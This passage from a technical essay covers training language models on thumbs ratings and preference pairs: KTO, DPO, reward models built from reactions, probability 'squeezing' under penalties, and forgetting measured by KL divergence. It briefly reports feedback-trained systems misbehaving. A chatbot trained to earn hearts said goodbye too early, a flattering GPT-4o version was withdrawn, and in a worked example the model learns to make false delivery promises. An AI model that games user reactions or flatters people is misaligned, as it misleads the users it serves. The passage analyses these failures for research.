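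A comparison may teach little about good behaviour if neither reply is good, as an early dataset on harmful replies shows. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to provoke a chat model into bad behaviour and mark the more harmful of two replies. The other reply counted as the preferred one, even if it was merely less harmful. The researchers judged such data poor for teaching good behaviour. Much like a thumbs-down, each comparison identified a reply to avoid but often contained none worth imitating.

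### Training on thumbs alone

DPO needs two outputs for the same prompt, so a developer with only thumbs data needs another loss. The best known is Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. KTO starts from the same quantity as DPO, the gain in an output's log-probability since training began. It compares this gain with the average gain across the outputs the model would now give, which equals the KL divergence from the reference model. This average in effect replaces the second output that DPO would need. The loss falls as the gain rises above the average for an output a person liked, or drops below it for an output a person disliked.

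The reference point also discourages the model from making a liked output more likely by changing its behaviour broadly, because the KL divergence then rises too and the loss barely improves. Sampling enough outputs to measure the divergence would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with an output from another prompt.

The loss flattens out at both extremes, so examples far from the reference point have little effect on training. This protects the model from some wrong labels, such as a thumbs-up on a clearly bad answer, but it can also keep the model from learning from hard but important examples.

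Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters and found that KTO did as well or better. The largest reported difference was on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, where KTO scored 53.5% and DPO scored 40.0%. When KTO used only one of the two outputs for each prompt, it still scored 50.0%. On another dataset, this one-output version used 72% less data than DPO. It won 63% of comparisons with reference answers and DPO won 60%, a difference within the margin of error.

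These results show that a training method can work without preference pairs, but they are weaker evidence about real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues made their binary labels by splitting preference pairs, marking the preferred output desirable and the rejected one undesirable. Many of the labels therefore came from a judge who had seen both answers, whereas a user who presses thumbs-down has usually seen only one. The researchers also expect DPO to do better when preferences contain little noise and few contradictions, which might be true of careful choices by a single trainer.

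*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes binary classifier optimisation, which trains the language model so that an output's gain in log-probability predicts whether it received a thumbs-up. The resulting loss is never smaller than the DPO loss, so reducing it also limits the DPO loss. In *Bathys* (2026), which describes AI agents for complex searches, KTO produced a better and more stable model than DPO from the same pool of data. The researchers note that they compared two complete training recipes, because the KTO model was trained on single labelled attempts and the DPO model on pairs.

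### A reward model built from reactions

A developer can also use thumbs ratings to train a reward model, a classifier that reads a conversation and estimates the probability that the user liked the last reply. Han and colleagues trained such a model on a million examples from Meta's chatbot, raising the share with Love reactions to 10% so that these rare positive cases would influence training. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users gave Love reactions.

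But the label may have little to do with the reply. Hearts were common in conversations about companionship and personal writing, and users often gave them as a friendly goodbye. Users rarely gave them for a refusal, even an appropriate one. A reward model trained on such data can learn which topics get hearts instead of which replies deserve them. In alternative-choice feedback, all the replies answer the same customer, so the topic and the customer's mood cannot explain why C was chosen over A.

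Han and colleagues used Anthropic's public dataset of helpful replies to measure how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single labelled replies instead of pairs. From each preference pair, they kept one reply at random, labelled it 1 if it was the preferred reply and 0 if it was the rejected one, and discarded the other. They trained one reward model on these single replies as a yes-or-no classifier, and another on the full pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then tested how accurately each model predicted which of two replies people had preferred in a separate test set. The classifier's accuracy was 3% lower, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 training examples.

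So a reward model can learn to compare replies without seeing any pairs. But as in the KTO experiments, the labels came from people who had compared two replies, and the prompts were not chosen by whether users reacted. The test therefore measures how much is lost by removing the pairs, not by replacing trained annotators with ordinary users. When Han and colleagues trained the chatbot itself to earn hearts, the most aggressive version earned 28% more of them but also began to say goodbye too early. OpenAI had a more serious problem in 2025, when it withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o that it had trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

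### Agreement and time

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to grade one, so one might expect comparisons to give more reliable labels. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested this with 800 machine translations, which 16 students rated from 1 to 5 and 14 students compared in pairs. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) had the same professional translators mark the errors in single translations and choose between two translations side by side. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) ran a similar test with computer-generated gestures. The studies use different measures of agreement, so only the numbers within a row are comparable.

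| Study | Material | Agreement on single items | Agreement on comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Translations, German to English | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Song and colleagues | Translations, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Song and colleagues | Translations, English to German | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| *To Rate or Not To Rate* | Gestures | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Paintings | 0.70 | 0.80 |

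Comparisons do better than ratings every time, but for text the advantage is tiny. In the student study it disappeared once the researchers adjusted for some people giving higher marks than others, which raised agreement on the ratings to 0.28. Reward models also learned more from the adjusted ratings than from the comparisons. The students were somewhat more consistent with themselves when comparing (0.51) than when rating (0.40), but with so few people the difference could have been due to chance. None of these studies tested a plain thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a choice among four options.

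The feedback format can also change which reply people prefer. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings and direct comparisons of the same replies could yield contradictory preferences in about 60% of the data. Ties explain some of this, since people gave two replies equal ratings 40.8% of the time and judged them equal in 30.9% of direct comparisons. When one reply was rated higher, the direct comparison favored it more often than not.

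Multi-level ratings are a possible compromise. A rating of "bad", "neutral" or "good" carries up to 1.58 bits and keeps the zero point. Kharyal and colleagues take one robot behaviour from each level and train a reward model to put them in the right order. In simulated robot tasks, this method matched or outperformed earlier methods based on ratings or comparisons. People who gave ratings in a user study reported a low workload, and Kharyal and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found rating less demanding than comparing. The translation students, however, found comparing slightly easier. They scored the comparison task 5.7 for ease and the rating task 4.8, on a scale where 10 was very easy.

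Richer answers take longer to give. Song and colleagues estimate that choosing between two translations costs about a third less than marking errors, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is quicker than either. In the word task run by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, people took 4.4 seconds to label one word, 6.5 to pick and label one of four, and 17.3 to rank four. With simulated annotators, their program needed 1,310 labels, 468 choices or 191 rankings to classify words with 75% accuracy. At the speeds measured in people, that would take about 95 minutes of labelling, 51 of choosing or 55 of ranking.

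The information gained per second from a choice peaked at three options, because each extra word took another 0.63 seconds and added less information than the one before. Chat replies take much longer to read than single words, which favours a shorter list, although the trainer reads the customer's message only once, however many replies follow. Under a different assumption about response times, the most efficient question was a choice between two options.

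## Where the probability goes when an output is penalised

If a developer responds to a thumbs-down on reply A by making A less likely, the other replies must become more likely in total. The usual training update gives most of that increase to whichever other reply was already the most likely, whether or not it is good.

### One step on the logits

Treat the four parcel replies as four tokens, each with its own logit $u_j$, and suppose the developer can change the logits directly. The log-probability of output $i$ is

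$$\log p_i = u_i - \log \sum_k e^{u_k}$$

Increasing $u_i$ raises the first term at a rate of 1 and the second at a rate of $p_i$, so $\log p_i$ grows at a rate of $1-p_i$. Increasing any other logit $u_j$ affects only the second term, so $\log p_i$ shrinks at a rate of $p_j$. To penalise output $i$, the developer moves every logit in the direction that lowers $\log p_i$, with a step size of $\eta$:

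$$u_i \leftarrow u_i - \eta\,(1-p_i), \qquad u_j \leftarrow u_j + \eta\, p_j \quad \text{for } j \neq i$$

When an output is penalised, the logit of each other option rises in proportion to that option's probability. The ratio between two options' probabilities depends on the difference between their logits, so the more likely option becomes even more likely relative to the less likely one.

A rival can still lose probability when its logit rises, because the softmax divides by the total. It gains only if its logit rises by more than the average, with each output weighted by its probability. For a small step, that condition is

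$$p_i + p_j > \sum_k p_k^2$$

The right-hand side is the chance that two independent samples from the model are the same. It is close to one when the model nearly always gives the same output, and small when the probability is spread over many outputs. The most likely of the other outputs always meets the condition, but the rest may fail it if the penalised output was already unlikely.

### The parcel replies after one update

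The table shows the effect of one step with $\eta = 1$. The last column uses the trainer's rewards from the earlier example, which were 2 for C, 1 for A, 0.5 for D and 0 for B.

| Update | A: blames courier | B: unfounded promise | C: explains tracing | D: refund policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Thumbs-down on A | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
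| Thumbs-down on D | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuning on C | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 1.18 |
| C preferred to A | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 1.21 |

A thumbs-down on A lowers its probability by 14 percentage points, of which B receives 8, C 5 and D 1. The average reply is now slightly worse, even though the trainer was right that A was poor, because more customers get a promise the shop can't keep. If the model gives B next and the trainer rejects that too, B drops to 0.12, but A rises again to 0.62 and C only reaches 0.21. The average reward rises to 1.06, mostly because the worst reply has become rare.

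Penalising the unlikely reply D has a stranger effect. A gains 11 percentage points, although D had only 5 to lose. The rest comes from B and C, which were not penalised. The sum of squared probabilities is 0.425, and when D is penalised, only A meets the condition for gaining.

When the trainer prefers C to A, the update raises $\log p_C$ and lowers $\log p_A$. The terms that depend on the other replies' probabilities cancel, so C's logit rises by 1, A's falls by 1, and the logits of B and D don't change. The probabilities of B and D still rise slightly, by the same factor, because the softmax total shrinks. Fine-tuning on C alone produces most of this effect without explicitly penalising A, because A has the most probability to lose.

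The comparison somewhat favours the preference pair, because the pair combines two pushes in one step. But a stronger penalty would not make up the difference, because B stays more probable than C however hard training pushes A down.

### What four logits leave out

A real model has no separate logit for each complete reply. All its logits come from the same parameters, so a step that makes A less likely also affects similar wordings and the answers to other customers. Ren and Sutherland (2025) measured this effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. When they fine-tuned a model on a preferred answer, paraphrases that the model had never seen also became more likely at first. When they trained with DPO, paraphrases of the rejected answer became less likely along with it. Penalising a rejected answer can therefore also make the preferred answer less likely if the two are very similar.

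Replies also contain many tokens, and the update acts on each token given the ones before it. If A and C both open with "Thanks for getting in touch", a thumbs-down on A makes those words less likely, which makes C less likely too. The cancellation in the last row of the table holds only while the two replies are identical. After the first word that differs, the model computes logits for two different contexts and nothing offsets the penalty on A's remaining words, so DPO can still shift probability to outputs outside the pair.

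DPO also scales its steps by $\beta$ and by a weight that starts at one half and shrinks. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the first step would be a twentieth of the size in the table. A plain penalty on $\log p_i$ has neither factor. It lowers the penalised logit by $\eta(1-p_i)$, so the step is largest when the output's probability is close to zero.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland coined the term "squeezing effect" for this flow of probability towards the output that was already most likely. For a simple softmax classifier, they proved that a penalty always lowers the probability of the penalised class and always raises that of the most likely other class. By their account, likely outputs also tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. The effect tends to be stronger when a few outputs hold most of the probability or when the penalised output was already unlikely.

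The researchers illustrated this with 50 classes. When all the classes were about equally likely, penalising one spread its lost probability evenly over the rest. When only a few were likely, penalising the top class raised the other likely ones and barely changed the unlikely ones. In that same case, penalising a class with a probability of about 0.00001 raised the top class sharply and lowered all the others, including the other likely ones.

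The last case resembles DPO on off-policy data, since the model being trained would rarely have written the rejected text. Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs at a time from two public datasets. During DPO, the preferred answers, the rejected answers and paraphrases of both all became less likely.

To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most probable token at each position in the preferred answers. The sum over an answer rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data with DPO. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers by less, from −130 to −90. So DPO was concentrating probability on the model's most probable next token, whether or not that token came next in the preferred answer. They suggest that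 this is why some models start repeating phrases after preference training, though they did not test that link directly.

Their remedy was to fine-tune the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that DPO would no longer be penalising something very unlikely. At first this made the model slightly worse, and it won 47% of comparisons against a model given the usual fine-tuning. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. After six passes, it won 67% and 54%, so the size of the benefit depends on the judge and on when training stops.

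### Easing off once an answer is unlikely

A more direct solution is to weaken the penalty when it has done its job. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected output's term in the DPO loss by a number between 0 and 1:

$$h = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.1)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected output's tokens. At $s = 0.2$ the penalty keeps 99% of its strength, at 0.1 it keeps half, and at 0.05 it keeps 8%. In the parcel example, with each reply treated as a single token, this gate would barely weaken a thumbs-down on A. A thumbs-down on D would raise A's probability to 0.61 instead of 0.71.

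On the smallest Pythia model, standard DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred answers by 11.9 and of unrelated answers by 27.6. With the gate, the log-probability of preferred answers rose by 1.2 and that of unrelated answers fell by only 1.4. The margin between preferred and rejected answers grew by 8.5 instead of 14.5, so a developer who watched only the margin would have thought the gated model was learning less. Part of the improvement comes indirectly from this smaller margin. It keeps the DPO weight from shrinking, so the training signal to raise the preferred answer's probability stays strong for longer.

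Mouiche and Bahi also tried fine-tuning on both answers first. The preferred answers still fell by 12.2, although unrelated answers fell less than before, by 20.3. This suggests that this remedy only partly solves the problem. It doesn't contradict the earlier win rates, which measured the quality of the text rather than its probability. Two existing variants of DPO that limit how far the margin grows prevented most or all of the fall in preferred answers without a gate.

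Squeezing was much more severe in some models than in others. LLaMA-7B showed almost no fall in its preferred answers under standard DPO, while Qwen1.5-7B, a model of the same size, showed a fall of 6.2 on the same data. The evidence that gating improves the replies themselves is also limited. Judge models favoured the gated versions in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but on only 30 prompts.

Penalising a narrow fault of style can damage a model's other abilities, even when the model trains on its own outputs. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes an attempt to stop a 27-billion-parameter model from repeating itself. The developers sampled 61,600 of its responses, found that 11.9% were bad, and ran DPO on 4,460 pairs. The share of bad responses fell to 7.7%, but accuracy on 300 grade-school mathematics problems dropped from 97.7% to 80.7%, and the average response became three times as long.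 The reported results don't show whether squeezing caused these changes.

### Learning mathematics from mistakes alone

The best evidence in favour of penalties comes from tasks where a program can check the answer. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. They trained one copy of a model only by rewarding correct solutions and another only by penalising incorrect ones. They then measured Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two sets of test problems.

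| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with correct ones weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The model trained only on mistakes never received a correct solution as a target, yet its single-attempt score on MATH rose by 12.5 points. It also kept its ability to solve problems when given many attempts, which the other copy partly lost. A second model, Qwen3-4B, did not improve when trained only on correct solutions, but training only on mistakes raised its single-attempt MATH score to 94.0.

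Zhu and colleagues explain this with nearly the same logit update as above. Penalising a wrong step shifts probability to the other steps the model already rated likely, and for these models those often included the right one. In the parcel example, the most likely alternative was B. The same mechanism therefore helps or harms depending on the quality of the model's second choices. This limits the study in two ways. It used only Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics, and performance declined after hundreds of steps of training on mistakes alone. Adding the correct solutions at a tenth of the usual weight prevented the decline.

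### A dispute about diversity

Zhu and colleagues take this formula to show that the method preserves the model's existing knowledge. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same formula but describes a rich-get-richer process that deprives less likely solutions of probability and ends in irreversible collapse.

When training penalises an output, where its probability goes depends on the shape of the distribution. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) considers a model with several dominant options and proves that the probability taken from one goes mainly to the others, which preserves some variety. If there is only one dominant option and training penalises something else, the dominant option becomes even more likely.

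Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that the second situation is common in reinforcement learning on mathematics. They trained a model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. The share of competition problems that the model could solve within 128 attempts did not rise steadily during training, whether the training set had 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 questions. To counter this, they alternated reinforcement learning with phases in which the model imitated its own earlier solutions, selected to favour unlikely ones. On one benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 63.3% of the problems within 128 attempts, 10 points more than with GRPO alone.

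This is weak evidence that penalties are to blame, since GRPO also rewards correct answers, which can narrow the distribution by itself. When Zhu and colleagues separated the two, the rewards caused most of the narrowing. There is also reason to expect less squeezing in reinforcement learning than in DPO on borrowed text, because a model that learns from its own samples penalises an output only as often as it produces it. It would give reply D once in 20 tries, so the odd result in the third row of the parcel table would seldom occur. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) therefore attributes squeezing to improper use of penalties, not to penalties as such.

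### Which words to blame

Penalising a whole answer lowers the probability of its greeting, grammar and correct steps along with the mistake. Normally, the good answers in a batch contain many of the same words, and rewarding those answers raises the words' probability again. *TTPO* (2026) notes that this correction disappears when training uses only bad answers. It therefore penalises only half the tokens in a failed answer, selecting those that were improbable at points where the model was otherwise confident.

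Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, use another method to choose which tokens to penalise. They have the model write an instruction that would make it reason badly, for instance by acting as a careless reasoner. They then compare each token's probability with and without that instruction, and penalise only the tokens that the instruction makes more likely. Their penalty for a token with probability $p$ is $1/(2-p)$, which never exceeds 1. A common alternative, $-\log(1-p)$, grows without limit as $p$ approaches one, so it would penalise full stops and spaces most. Without any correct answers to learn from, models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters gained an average of 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points respectively on seven mathematics benchmarks.

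The effect of a penalty also depends on how confident the model was at each point. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) cut off incorrect solutions at a chosen point and had the model continue from there 64 times. A 4-billion-parameter model reached the right answer 7% of the time when the cut came where it was confident about the next words, and 16% of the time when the cut came where it was uncertain. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3% and 16%. The model is more likely to repeat its confident mistakes, so those should receive the stronger penalty. At uncertain points it still has good options, and a penalty may take them away.

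The researchers proved a version of this for a single step. A stronger penalty makes the distribution over the remaining options more concentrated or leaves it unchanged. In the parcel example, one thumbs-down raises B's share of the probability not held by A from 50% to 52%. Yeo and colleagues changed GRPO to penalise confident tokens more and uncertain ones less, and to do the reverse when rewarding correct answers. With this change, the 4-billion-parameter base model averaged 20.2% on a 2024 mathematics competition, up from 12.5% with ordinary GRPO. The gain was smaller, from 70.6% to 73.5%, for a model of the same size that had already learned to reason.

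*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret in which near misses gave a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers. A penalty on the model's own output is more likely to fall on a near miss than a penalty on text from elsewhere.

### Bad outputs that almost never appear

Some outputs are bad enough that a developer wants to eliminate them even if they are rare. Over billions of queries, a one-in-a-million failure happens thousands of times. Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to eliminating such outputs because it directly penalises only what the model produces. As a bad output becomes rarer, training penalises it less often.

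Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to go looking for such outputs. It learns to imitate the distribution

$$\sigma(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{-\beta r(x,y)}$$

which favours low-reward outputs that the main model could still plausibly give. Here $\beta$ sets how strongly the search favours low rewards. The main model then lowers the probability of whatever the second model finds, while ordinary reinforcement learning keeps up its average reward.

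In a small test, a model completed "This man is a" with two tokens, so the exact probability of a swear word could be calculated. Standard methods reduced it quickly and then stalled. The new method kept reducing it, with nearly the same average reward. In tests with models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, on a mix of ordinary and adversarial prompts, the new method gave a better balance between average reward and the frequency of bad outputs. It also seemed to make the models more resistant to an automated attack that adds optimised text to the prompt.

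The method deliberately penalises unlikely outputs, which is where squeezing should be worst. But squeezing is harmful only if the most likely output is bad, and the ordinary reinforcement learning done alongside helps keep the most likely outputs good. In the parcel table, penalising D slightly raises the average reward because probability moves to A, which is better. The main drawbacks are that each step needs two sets of samples, and that using the same computation for longer ordinary training worked better when the models had more left to learn. The method also leaves the developer with a second model that specialises in harmful text.

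### When "not this" is enough

Suppose the trainer penalises A, B and D whenever the model gives them, but never penalises C. With $\eta = 1$ and each penalty weighted by how often the model gives that reply, the average change per reply is −0.09 for A's logit, −0.03 for B's, −0.01 for D's and +0.13 for C's. Rewarding C every time the model gave it would produce the same average changes. When every bad answer is penalised, the probability they lose can only go to the good answers.

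This also helps explain the mathematics results. The probability of a wrong solution is one minus the probability of a right one, so under Zhu and colleagues' definitions, lowering the first is the same as raising the second. The two copies of the model differed because training uses only a few samples at a time. If all eight solutions to a hard problem are wrong, the copy that learns from correct solutions learns nothing from it. If all eight are right, that copy is trained further on solutions it has already found, while the copy that learns from wrong solutions isn't updated on that problem.

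Unlike a program that checks answers, customers don't catch every mistake immediately. They see at once that blaming the courier (A) is unhelpful, but they discover only the next day that a promised delivery (B) was never coming. If they give thumbs-downs to A but not to B, the average update raises B's logit more than C's, and training makes the false promise more common.

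## Why an alternative the model already finds likely may be a better target

When the trainer clicks on C, which explains how to trace the parcel, the developer knows which reply should gain the probability that A loses. Alternatively, a customer-service manager could write a better reply from scratch, and the developer could train on that.

The model already gives C a probability of 0.15, so making C its usual reply takes a smaller change than teaching it a reply it would almost never write. A smaller change should do less damage to the model's other abilities. Feedback on replies like A and C also bears directly on what customers will see, because the model does send such replies. The size of the change can be calculated, but experiments are needed to show whether a smaller change does less damage and whether it matters who wrote the training text. The results so far are mixed.

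### What it costs to make one reply certain

Suppose training continues until the model always gives the same reply, which had probability $p$ under the reference model. The new policy puts a probability of 1 on that reply and 0 on every other, so only one term of the KL divergence remains:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = 1 \cdot \ln \frac{1}{p} = \ln \frac{1}{p}$$

For C this is ln(1/0.15), or 1.9 nats, and for D it is 3.0. If the model would give the manager's reply once in a billion tries, it is 20.7 nats. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the standard RLHF objective subtracts 0.19 from the reward for always giving C and 2.07 for always giving the manager's reply, so the manager's reply scores higher only if its reward is at least 1.9 higher than C's. The trainer in the earlier example valued C at 2 and A at 1, so the manager's reply would have to be much better than C.

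The formula is sensitive to exact wording. Guaranteeing a particular 100-token reply with a probability of 0.9 at every token requires a change of 10.5 nats, even though the reply is ordinary for the model. Usually the developer needs only an acceptable reply, not one particular wording. Let $P$ be the total probability of all the acceptable replies. The smallest change that guarantees one of them is to keep their proportions and scale them all up by $1/P$, which is a change of $\ln(1/P)$ nats. If both C and D are acceptable, $P$ is 0.20 and the required change falls to 1.6 nats. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that no other policy that always succeeds is closer to the starting one. They also show that a developer can sample from this policy by drawing replies from the model and discarding the failures. So training on many different good replies requires a smaller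 change than training repeatedly on a single approved text.

A KL divergence also depends on which policy comes first. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ weights each reply by its old probability and becomes infinite if the new policy gives zero probability to any reply the old policy could produce. To compare the two directions, suppose training raises the target's probability to 0.9 and reduces the probabilities of all other replies by the same factor.

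| Target | Starting probability | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.15 | 1.40 | 1.55 |
| The manager's reply | 0.000000001 | 18.3 | 2.30 |

The divergence for the manager's reply is 13 times that for C in one direction, but only 1.5 times in the other, shown in the last column. That column measures how much of its old behaviour the model gives up, and either target displaces most of it. This weakens the argument for C, because Shenfeld and colleagues found that the direction in the last column better predicted damage to other abilities. But the table covers one prompt in isolation, with probabilities that can move freely. A real model has to change its shared parameters to learn the manager's reply, and the table leaves out the effect of those changes on other prompts.

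### Forgetting and distance

Training a model on one task can erode its ability at others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To find out what determines how much a model forgets, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They used either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, without a KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings and tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. Models trained with reinforcement learning improved at the new task while their earlier abilities barely changed, whereas those trained with supervised fine-tuning improved but forgot substantially. The amount of forgetting tracked $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, measured on prompts from the new task. In a curve fitted to the results, KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting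 ($R^2 = 0.71$).

A smaller experiment comes closer to testing the argument for C. Researchers trained a simple network to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, "8" was as correct as "4". The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that it forgot. KL predicted the forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96, or 0.93 in the direction that leads to $\ln(1/p)$. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved had an $R^2$ of at most 0.58.

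The researchers then found the fully correct set of labels closest to the network's starting probabilities. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, while fine-tuning on arbitrary correct labels caused more. All the labels were correct, so the difference must come from how far they were from what the network already tended to answer. This is good evidence that a likely target can be better than an equally correct but unlikely one, though only for a three-layer network with ten possible answers.

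### When the model's own answers still do damage

The scaling result above implies that a developer would get the closest correct labels by sampling from the starting network and keeping the correct answers. This method works much less well in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). It compared fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, sampled before training, with fine-tuning on correct answers from a much larger model and with GRPO. The table shows the average fall in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points, with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ in brackets.

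| Model and new task | Own answers | Larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

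Fine-tuning on the model's own answers caused less forgetting than fine-tuning on the larger model's answers in three of six rows and more in the other three. So using the model's own answers as targets does not guarantee less forgetting. One possible reason is that the researchers drew only five samples per prompt and trained on them twice. That pushes the model towards a few exact wordings, each with a probability $p$ far below the total probability $P$ of all correct answers, so the required change is closer to $\ln(1/p)$ than to $\ln(1/P)$.

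The researchers largely solved the problem by having Qwen models generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Fine-tuning then matched or beat the accuracy it reached with the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern. A form of reinforcement learning that kept sampling new answers from the model but trained only on correct ones caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, which also penalises wrong ones. An offline method that penalised wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. Continual sampling therefore seems to protect a model's abilities better than penalties do.

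After thousands of updates, C may no longer resemble what the model writes. Training on a few hundred clicks, deploying the new version and then collecting more should therefore be safer than saving up a year of clicks for one large run.

Training on fresh samples has limits too. In a simulation with bell curves instead of text, Chen and colleagues found that on-policy training preserved old behaviour when the new target was fairly close, but began to forget it as they moved the target further away. When the simulated policy had only one peak, on-policy training forgot slightly more than imitation of the target, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old behaviour compared with 0.64 for imitation. They argue that real language models are more like the version with several peaks.

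### The same distance, different damage

The link between KL and forgetting is weaker in some experiments than in others. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks, so a straight line accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a case where reinforcement learning moved a model further in KL than fine-tuning did, yet preserved more of its ability at an earlier task. Reinforcement learning seems to have reused the parts of the network that already worked, whereas fine-tuning overwrote some of them.

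*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the text and a teacher model guides it. By one measure of drift, the two methods moved the student almost the same distance (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the fine-tuned student retained 83% of its earlier performance and the distilled one 95%. The experiment was small, but it suggests that two changes of equal size can reduce earlier performance by quite different amounts.

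*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a token-level explanation by comparing ordinary fine-tuning data with text the model generated itself. In self-generated text, a token tends to be either one the model found likely or one it chose when it was uncertain. Fine-tuning data also contains many tokens that the model found unlikely while strongly favouring another. The researchers call these "confident conflicts", and when they left them out of the training loss, forgetting nearly disappeared.

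Two replies can have the same total probability even if many tokens lower it slightly in one and a single token lowers it sharply in the other. A 100-token reply with a probability of 0.813 at every token has a total negative log-probability of 20.7 nats. So does a reply with a single one-in-a-billion word and near-certain tokens everywhere else. Only the second reply contradicts a confident prediction by the model, so training on it may do more damage.

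The manager's reply might contain only two or three such tokens, but they may be what the model most needs to learn. If the model is sure that customers have 14 days to ask for a refund and the manager writes 30, the "30" is a confident conflict. A developer could leave it out of the loss and train on the rest of the reply, but that would preserve the mistake.

### A precedent from machine translation

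Machine translation researchers compared a system's own best candidate with a human-written target long before large language models. *An End-to-End Discriminative Approach to Machine Translation* (Liang, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues, 2006) describes a system trained to translate French into English phrase by phrase. Each training step moved the system's weights towards a target translation and away from its current output, using essentially the same rule as the robot planner. The paper compares three ways of choosing the target. "Bold" updating used the human reference translation and skipped any sentence whose reference the system could not produce. "Local" updating used whichever of the system's own top-scoring translations best matched the reference. "Hybrid" updating used the reference if the system could produce it and the local target otherwise. The table gives scores on BLEU, which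 measures how closely a translation's wording matches the reference, after training on 5,000 sentences.

| System | Bold | Local | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases stay in order | 34.3 | 34.6 | 34.5 |
| Neighbouring phrases can swap | 33.5 | 34.7 | 33.6 |
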